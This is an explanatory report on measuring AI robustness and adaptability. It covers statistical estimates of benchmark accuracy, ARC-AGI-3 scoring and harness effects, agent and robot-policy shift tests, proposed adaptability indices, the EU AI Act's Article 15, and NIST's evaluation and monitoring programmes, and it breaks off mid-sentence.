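| Unlimited | 0 | ±7.8 points |

Asking a model the same benchmark questions repeatedly eventually removes all doubt about its score on that benchmark, but hardly improves the estimate of how it would score on similar questions. Improving that estimate requires more questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on that wider population.

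### How a mixed model estimates generalised accuracy

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields. A simple version, of the kind that *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) used to compare seven language models, is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = α + βᵢ + rⱼ, with rⱼ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

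Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that language model i answers question j correctly, α sets the general level, βᵢ reflects the ability of model i, and rⱼ is higher for easier questions. The analyst fits all of these to the results at once. The rⱼ are called *random effects* because the method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, whose spread in difficulty is σ. Generalised accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over that population.

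Suppose that α + βᵢ = 1 and, for simplicity, that r is −2, 0 or 2 equally often. The model's chances of answering hard, medium and easy questions correctly are then 27%, 73% and 95%. Its generalised accuracy is the average of these, 65%, rather than the 73% for a medium question.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). For generalised accuracy, the GLMM gave estimates similar to plain averages, but often with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty is normally distributed. NIST says the method offers some ways to check these assumptions.

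The fitted difficulties show that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question varied more on the arguments than on the table problems, where they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong.

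A GLMM cannot by itself correct for contamination. If all the models have seen a question, it looks easy, and the method estimates that similar questions are easy too. Generalised accuracy will then be too high for new questions. If only some models have seen it, the simple formula above is wrong, because it assumes that a question has the same difficulty for every model once general ability is accounted for.

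The result also applies only to the population that the random effects represent. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which compared language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, treated the papers as a random sample but the questions as fixed. Its statistical model therefore supports conclusions about similar papers, but not about other questions.

Generalised accuracy also does not predict accuracy in a shifted domain. Suppose a language model answers 60% of chemistry questions and 90% of physics questions correctly, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its generalised accuracy is 75%, and with enough questions the margin of error might shrink to ±2 points. A chemistry laboratory that relied on this figure would find the model right only 60% of the time, far outside the margin, even if every benchmark question had been new to the model.

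## Which measures of adaptability have been proposed for language models and agents?

To measure how quickly a language model can learn something unfamiliar, testers have to put it in a situation it doesn't understand and let it act, because a benchmark of new questions only shows how well the model answers them. They usually test *agents*, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools or choosing actions. Some of the proposed measures come with large experiments, while others are little more than a formula.

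### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 simple video games, 25 public and 110 private. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to compare how efficiently people and AI systems acquire new skills. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also gave the private games largely different mechanics from the public ones, to limit the effect of contamination.

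The score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's count, the paper gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, with level l having weight l. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

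game score = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), Σ l·S_l / (1 + … + n)]

The first term stops an agent from making up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

To set the baseline h, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the players who finished by how many actions they took and used the upper median, which is the third-lowest count when four or five players finish.

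An invented game with five levels shows how the parts fit together:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The game score is 6.22/15, or 41.5%, which is below the cap of 10/15.

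The score for level 2 depends on whether the cap of 1.15 is applied before or after squaring. The printed formula applies it before, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, but the text of the same paper sets the maximum at 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which describes an agent for these games and uses the official scoring program, gives the formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²). The table uses this version, and the printed formula would give the game a score of 43.8%.

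Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level instead of 50%. In official runs, the testers stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so any finished level scores at least 4%.

A benchmark score therefore differs from the share of games solved. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. In games of five levels, an agent that matched the baseline on the first four but never finished the last would score 67%. The second agent would score higher even though it can't do the hardest part of any game and the first is only a little slow.

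The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it included only games that at least two of the ten players finished, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all. The human baseline also leaves out players who gave up on a level, so it reflects only those who succeeded.

Because the count starts at the agent's first contact with the game, every exploratory action counts against the agent, and learning quickly raises its score. But a low count can also come from good guesses based on similar games in the training data. The test can't distinguish such guesses from learning, because it includes no copy of the agent that is prevented from learning during the game. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent isn't penalised for deliberating for an hour before each move, although the leaderboard shows the cost of each run beside its score.

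### One model, two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score on the private games reserved for testing commercial models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the same day, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports side by side. They differ in the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test:

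| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI had already argued that memory was limiting its models' performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that retained reasoning and condensed long conversations.

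TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's higher score on the adapter. The article also corrects a comparison TNW had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where the gap between the two models is 55 points rather than 92.

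Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the "real" score depends on what the score is meant to measure. The foundation originally held that official scores should use no harness, because a harness can contain its designer's solutions. It cited a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had built the harness around a few public games, and their strategies did not work on all the others.

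This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which adds memory rather than strategies for the games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Memory also matters more here than in an ordinary question-and-answer test, because an agent can't learn from experience it has lost. Someone who plans to use Astra with these features switched on would reasonably look at the higher score.

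The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. It also resembles the set-up at release, which carried a model's whole reply into its next turn. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the rise to 99.9%, and it is still very large.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the adapter run or to finished levels only, because using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of all levels would give a score above 90%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a step change in how efficiently AI learns to solve new environments. The results support this for the model and harness together, but the 37-point gap shows how much of the efficiency depends on what the harness retains.

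Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence, because these games are easier and developers can study them in advance. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. *Schema* (2026), which describes another agent for ARC-AGI-3, uses the 25 public games because the private ones are not available for general academic use. VISTA uses the same set.

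### Reworded requests and broken tools

At work, an agent is far more likely to face a reworded request or a database that stops responding than a game with unknown rules. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested how agents cope with such changes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Princeton researchers summarise the study in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The study covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task attempted five times.

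The study has twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between repeated attempts, robustness, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reproduce the formulas. The three for robustness have the same form:

R = min(accuracy under the change / accuracy without it, 1)

*Fault robustness* measures how well an agent performs when its tools fail, for example with timeouts or error messages. *Environment robustness* measures the same for harmless changes to the agent's surroundings, such as reordered table columns, and *prompt robustness* for instructions reworded without a change in meaning. If an agent completes 70% of tasks normally, 67% with faults, 69% with reordered columns and 56% with reworded instructions, dividing each of the last three rates by 70% gives scores of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.80.

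The study's results partly fit this invented pattern. The agents often handled real infrastructure failures well but remained vulnerable to trivial differences in wording. The comment describes these findings but gives no scores.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, each new generation of models completed more tasks, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The comment concludes that buyers cannot assume a more capable model is a more reliable one. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and the models predate the 2026 generation.

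The formula is the ratio A(1,2)/A(1,1) capped at 1, so it still favours agents that start with a low score. The cap also biases the average over many tests downwards, which makes a harmless change look slightly harmful. For example, if a change has no effect, chance might produce ratios of 0.95 in one test and 1.05 in another. These average 1, but capping the second at 1 lowers the average to 0.975.

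The ratio can also miss the problem that prompt robustness is meant to detect. Suppose an agent completes eight of ten tasks with the original wording and eight with the new wording, but fails a different two each time. Its prompt robustness is 1, even though the wording seems to decide the outcome on four of the ten tasks. Lassiter and Bent also list *worst success*, the share of tasks that an agent completes under every variation, which is 60% in this example.

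However, a single attempt per wording can't show that the wording changed the result, because the same agent may succeed on a request once and fail on it the next time. Repeated attempts can also show whether an agent that completes 70% of tasks fails on the same 30% every time, in which case a person can take those over, or on a different 30% each time.

### Changes before and during a robot's task

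For robots, the timing of a change matters as well as its type. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this with simulated robot arms that carry out household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The system being tested is a *policy*, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The benchmark has 22 *static shifts*, which the tester sets before the task starts, and 20 *runtime shifts*, which happen while the robot is working. An object might be in an unusual place from the beginning, for example, or move as the robot reaches for it. The researchers evaluated 17 policies on eight tasks. Six of the policies show the range of results:

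| Policy | Normal success | Static shifts | Runtime shifts | Static drop | Runtime drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% | 29.7 | 16.7 |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 41.8 | 27.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 38.2 | 32.5 |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 26.6 | 19.5 |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% | 25.1 | 28.4 |

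Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32.1 points under static shifts and 26.5 points under runtime shifts. Success under normal conditions was a poor predictor of success under either kind of shift, since FastWAM beats π0.5 under normal conditions but loses to it under both. The absolute drop is misleading here too, because π0 has the smallest static drop of the 17 but completes fewer than four tasks in ten under static shifts.

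The two averages come from lists of different changes, so they don't show that runtime shifts are easier. Comparing the same change at both times is more informative, and neither timing was always easier. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where an object belonged moved before the start, and 29.2% when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task. Perhaps a robot that starts with a normal view has already done the part of the task that depends most on that view. Testing only one kind of timing would have missed a serious weakness.

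To find out whether policies make use of new information, the researchers ran five of them with the camera image frozen at the last moment before the change. They then compared the benefit of live images with and without a change:

G = (live − frozen, with a change) − (live − frozen, without a change)

When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, a benefit of 5.4 percentage points. Without a change, the benefit was 51.5 points. G is the difference between these two benefits, −46.1 points. All five policies had a negative average G, between −4.1 and −19.8, so live images helped less after a change, when the robot needed them most. But G would also be negative if the change made the task too difficult, so a negative G does not by itself show that a policy failed to use new information.

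In another experiment, pausing the robot in response to the change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, bringing them to within 4 points of their normal level. For the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, pausing lowered success by 16 points. It is unclear why pausing helped the other four so much, since some changes, such as a moved object, presumably don't go away.

Policies succeeded much less often when shifts were combined. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one static shift and 92.5% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The other four policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% under the same combination. Because the evaluation had eight tasks, a score near 12.5% could mean that one task remained solvable and the other seven did not. The policies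 differ so much that their similar scores make this a real possibility, and only an oracle trained on the combined shifts could show whether the other tasks were still feasible.

The researchers trained something like an oracle for single shifts by giving π0.5 extra training on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations each, covering five kinds of change. On tasks outside this extra training, its average success under these changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The tasks with obstacles were therefore feasible, and the original policy had failed to transfer its existing skills to them. With changed cameras, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, which could mean either that these tasks are harder or that the policy needs more training.

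*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes its runtime tests as measuring online adaptation. The policies react to what they see but don't learn from one attempt to the next. To test whether an agent improves with use, a tester would give it a series of related tasks and compare its performance with that of a copy whose memory is erased after each task.

### Adaptability Delta

A much simpler proposal makes a comparison of this kind. *Adaptability Delta*, which Lassiter and Bent attribute to AlShikh and colleagues (2025), is the gain from a few worked examples:

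Adaptability Delta = few-shot performance − zero-shot performance

In a *zero-shot* test, the model receives only the task, while in a *few-shot* test it also receives some solved examples. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model gains from experience with the new task. This is an advantage over the Temporal Adaptation Score, which follows a model that has stopped learning.

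The trouble is that a system that already does well has little left to gain. Three invented systems face the same task:

| System | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Adaptability Delta | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 92% | 95% | 3 points | 38% |
| Average | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 50% |
| Wrong format | 5% | 90% | 85 points | 89% |

The strong system gives the most correct answers in both tests but has the lowest Adaptability Delta. The last system's answers were mostly correct from the start, but the grading program rejected their format. It learned the right format from the examples, which is useful but hardly enough to make it the most adaptable of the three.

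Dividing the gain by the room for improvement, as in the last column, reduces the penalty for strong systems. But this share becomes erratic near 100%, where a system that improves from 98% to 99% makes half of the possible gain by answering one more question in a hundred correctly. It is safest to report both scores and the number of examples.

*Multi-step task resilience*, from the same source, penalises success more directly. It is the number of tasks in which an agent recovers from an initial error or ambiguity, divided by the total number of multi-step tasks. An agent that has such a problem in 50 of 100 tasks and recovers in 40 of them scores 40%, while an agent that completes all 100 without a problem scores 0%. Dividing by the number of tasks in which a problem occurred would give the first agent 80% and leave the second without a score, which is reasonable because it had nothing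 to recover from.

### The Fluidity Index

Ngoiya and Bao (2025), in *Fluidity Index*, propose to measure how well a model's predictions keep up with a changing environment. For each change i, they define *accuracy adaptation* as

AAᵢ = 1 − |new prediction − old prediction| / change in the environment

The Fluidity Index is the sum of these values divided by the number of changes. Suppose a warehouse's daily orders rise from 20 to 30, a change of 10, and a model had correctly predicted 20 before the rise:

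| New prediction | Error | Accuracy adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 too low | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 too low | 1 |
| 40 | 10 too high | −1 |
| 10 | 20 too low | 0 |

If higher scores are better, a model that never changes its prediction gets full marks and one that is exactly right gets zero. Ngoiya and Bao avoid this result when they explain the formula, describing 0 as "precise alignment", values near 1 as poor responsiveness and negative values as overreaction, which makes 0 the ideal score. But when they discuss their results, they contradict this explanation by associating high scores with sophisticated understanding and adaptation.

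Even with 0 as the ideal, the index has three faults:

- It ignores direction. The model that predicts 10 orders when the true number has risen to 30 gets the same ideal score as the one that predicts 30.
- Opposite errors cancel out. A model that stays at 20 after one such change and jumps to 40 after another has an index of (1 − 1)/2 = 0.
- The formula never compares a prediction with the truth. A model that goes from 70 to 80 as orders rise from 20 to 30 also gets a 0, although it is wrong by 50 both times.

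Replacing the old prediction in the formula with the new state of the environment would fix all three. The score would then be 1 for the model that predicts 30, 0 for the one that stays at 20 and −1 for the one that falls to 10.

The index would still depend on the more basic assumption that the right answer changes whenever the environment does, which doesn't always hold. For example, a patient's diagnosis should stay the same when a hospital replaces its scanner. The original index, whose ideal value is 0, would count a robust classifier as unresponsive in this case.

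Ngoiya and Bao refer to experiments but publish no Fluidity Index for any model, so there are no results to check against either reading.

### The Adaptivity Index

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, uses the word "adaptivity" for something else, namely how little a system depends on people to configure it. Developers normally choose many settings for each new task, such as how fast a network learns, how large it is and when training stops. Kriuk's *Adaptivity Index* is

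α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

where h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a system that experts have tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance divided by that of the hand-tuned system, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings and scores 90%:

| System | Settings | Score | 1 − h/h_max | ρ | Adaptivity Index |
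|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 50 | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half automatic | 25 | 90% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Automatic but weak | 0 | 45% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ready-made and frozen | 0 | 81% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Performance affects the score, so a useless system cannot score well just by having no settings. But the middle two systems tie even though one performs twice as well as the other. The hand-tuned system scores 0 however well it performs, because it saves no human work.

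The larger problem, shown in the last row, is that a frozen model that never adjusts to anything can score 0.90 if nobody has to configure it. Kriuk's definition of adaptive intelligence excludes such a model because it requires a system to reconfigure itself according to what it infers about the task, but the formula omits this requirement.

Settings are also hard to count. Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt template as a setting, but it is unclear whether a prompt with ten instructions counts as one setting or ten. He concedes that the index is crude and that developers could game the count by fixing their choices when they design the system. His book is theoretical and reports no new benchmark results.

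The index could still help an organisation estimate how much expert labour a system will need across many tasks. It does not measure how the system copes when conditions change, because the formula includes no comparison of performance before and after a shift.

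## What do laws, standards and official test programmes ask developers to measure?

The EU's AI Act will soon require companies that sell certain AI systems in the European Union to make them robust, although researchers still disagree about how to measure robustness. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in medical devices, such as a classifier that reads scans, and systems that help select job applicants or judge creditworthiness.

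### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under Article 15 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider (the company responsible for the system) must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the system's level of robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

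The Act does not name a metric or set a threshold for any of this. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness in the Act concerns unintended problems, including distribution shift, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. They also argue that "as resilient as possible" defines the "appropriate" level of robustness. But what is possible depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain.

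Providers can choose their own accuracy metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under one metric than another. In the label-shift version of the two-hospital example, accuracy falls from 90% to 78% only because a larger share of hospital 2's patients are sick. If the provider reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the classifier's accuracy on healthy patients (98%) and on sick patients (58%), the score is 78% at both hospitals. Both figures are correct, and Article 15 does not rule out either metric.

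The Act does not define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency. By that measure, a classifier that keeps improving can look less consistent than one that is always less accurate. Suppose one classifier's accuracy over four quarters is 62%, 61%, 62% and 61%, and another's is 80%, 84%, 88% and 92%. The first looks more consistent because its standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the second.

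The Act regulates whole systems, while researchers usually test models. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backups, which can make a system much more accurate than the model inside it. Suppose the system sends a radiologist the 30% of hospital 2's scans for which the classifier's confidence is lowest, and the radiologist gets 95% of them right. If the classifier classifies 85% of the remaining scans correctly, the system's accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 95% = 88%, compared with 78% for the classifier alone.

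### Systems that go on learning

If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, radiologists might check only the scans that a classifier flags as diseased. The new training data would then correct the classifier's false alarms but not its missed cases, so it could learn to flag fewer scans and miss even more cases.

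This rule does not require developers to measure how fast a system recovers from a change or how much it forgets. At most, the general duty of consistent performance covers these measurements. The rule also leaves out systems that no longer learn after deployment. These systems can change their own inputs too, as when a film recommender gradually alters its users' tastes. Nolte and colleagues think the general accuracy requirement may oblige providers to deal with such cases.

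### New dates and late standards

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, a year later. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed both, and the National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 15 would apply to the hospital classifier from August 2028.

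EU product law normally leaves the details to technical standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard as *harmonised*, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards for the AI Act, including one on robustness, by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed the postponement.

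Nolte and colleagues want the standards to explain how to choose an accuracy metric, how to measure consistency and how much consistency is enough. A provider without a harmonised standard to follow has to justify its own choices on these points.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* translates the article into yes/no checks, one of which is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes to this check even if the system had failed every test.

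### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

International standards give more technical help. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers developers to ISO/IEC TS 25058 for general guidance on evaluating robustness and to the ISO/IEC 24029 series for neural networks. Part 1 of that series, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property instead of testing it on examples.

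For instance, a proof might establish that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% can never alter the classifier's answer for a particular scan. This covers every such change, including combinations no tester would think of. But scans from hospital 2 show different patients and are not slightly altered copies of scans from hospital 1, so the proof gives no information about the classifier's accuracy at hospital 2.

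The statistical methods in part 1 can be more useful for domain shift, because a developer with labelled data from hospital 2 can calculate performance on that data. The developer still has to decide which hospitals to test and what result is good enough.

NIST has also avoided detailed rules in its proposal for an international standard on AI testing. It did not expect its draft to prescribe specific methods, because methods are changing so fast.

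### NIST's contextual robustness index

NIST developed the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The index is meant to measure how well a system maintains its performance across real-world contexts and user expectations.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were based on language models, and each had one of three tasks: planning trips, planning meals, or discussing television series without giving away the plot. NIST tested them in three ways. *Model testing* used scripted prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by revealing a plot twist. In *field testing*, people used it as an ordinary customer might.

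Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the index combines the results in a *measurement tree*, in which each score summarises the scores below it. From the bottom up, the calculation has five steps:

1. Convert each answer from a human tester or expert annotator to a risk score between 0 and 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Average the scores for each question.
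3. Average the questions answered by annotators, and separately those answered by testers.
4. Average these two scores to get one for each kind of testing. Model testing has only annotators' scores.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

For the field testers' questionnaires, the median replaces the mean. The published scores fit a simple conversion for questions with a seven-point scale, such as one from "unhelpful" (1) to "helpful" (7):

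risk = 10 × (7 − answer) / 6

An answer of 6 gives a risk of 1.67, and the middle answer, 4, gives 5.

NIST (2025) published the scores of three applications:

| | Travel planner | TV assistant | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, average | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
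| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, average | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues use the trees to find each application's weak points. They don't rank the models, because the pilot scores have no margins of error. Recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules.

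### How much the formula matters

The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 is the highest of its scores from three kinds of testing. It comes from model testing, which used eight scripted prompts for this task. Field testers were much happier with the planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may cope badly with scripted prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. They also acknowledge that the high scores rest on small samples. Taking the maximum means that an unreliable result from one kind of testing can determine the overall score. Averaging the three scores would give 4.16.

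The TV assistant's score also depends on using the median of field testers' scores rather than the mean. Their scores for five questions were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0, with a median of 5 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would reduce the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have the highest of the three scores, and the overall score would be 3.55.

Some scores barely differ between the applications. For superfluous information, all three scored 4.69 in red teaming and between 7.41 and 7.42 in field testing. Because the applications perform different tasks, such close agreement suggests that these scores reflect the annotators or the scoring procedure more than the applications. Two annotators made all the content quality annotations, of which there were only 65 across the pilot.

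CoRIx also doesn't match its name because, like worst-domain accuracy, it measures how bad performance gets, not how well the system maintains it. Suppose one system has a risk of 6 in all three kinds of testing, and another has risks of 0, 0 and 6. Both have an overall score of 6, even though the first performs equally badly everywhere and the second is excellent until conditions change. The separate scores for each kind of testing do show these differences, but they are hard to interpret because annotators and testers answered different sets of questions in each.

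NIST plans to add margins of error and consider giving some questions more weight. In September 2026, it listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so a good CoRIx score does not amount to official approval.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change later. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, reviewed current practice using 87 papers and three workshops. Participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

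- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its service remains consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether it is transparent to people and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

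The first category is closest to robustness as defined here. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, or gradual change, as a challenge and how often to monitor as an open question. They do not recommend a metric. In their view, the field still lacks mature best practices, validated methods and common terminology.

In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on the narrower problem of how a manufacturer can change an AI medical device after authorisation. The guidance describes a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with its application. The plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

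In the plan, the manufacturer proposes performance criteria that an updated device must meet, and the FDA reviews them. For example, a manufacturer might promise not to release a retrained classifier if its accuracy falls by more than 1 point at any of three hospitals. Suppose retraining changes the three accuracies from 90%, 78% and 70% to 91%, 84% and 68%. The average rises from 79.3% to 81%, but the update fails because accuracy at the third hospital falls by 2 points. Burgon and colleagues' measures of learning, potential and retention could help with such criteria.

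A change control plan covers changes to the device, but performance can also decline when the device stays the same and its patients or scanners change. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure and detect such declines in practice.

### An evaluation for each organisation

NIST's most recent proposal leaves the choice of tests to the user. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), titled *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and took comments until 6 October. Under the draft, an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

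Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". He sees the lack of a standard list of tests as a strength. According to the draft, a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and Marks fears that organisations with a fixed list would care more about passing than about what the results mean.

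Because of this flexibility, results from different organisations may not be comparable. Two hospitals testing the same classifier could both follow the framework, yet one could find a loss of 12 points by measuring the source drop and the other a loss of 2 by measuring the target drop.

### What an audit has to specify

An auditor judging a provider's evidence needs to know exactly what the provider is claiming. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out to establish what every robustness audit should include. Providers have a strong incentive to meet their obligations under the AI Act, since a breach can cost them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

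The researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 general requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and their comments led to a 44th requirement, about components and suppliers that the provider does not control.

This is good evidence that practitioners find the requirements reasonable, but not that the requirements improve audits. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how effective the requirements are in real audits. Their literature search may also have missed purely technical work, because it required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey".

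They treat robustness as specific to the conditions tested, so evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, which fits Taori and colleagues' results for image classifiers. A robustness claim therefore has to specify three things:

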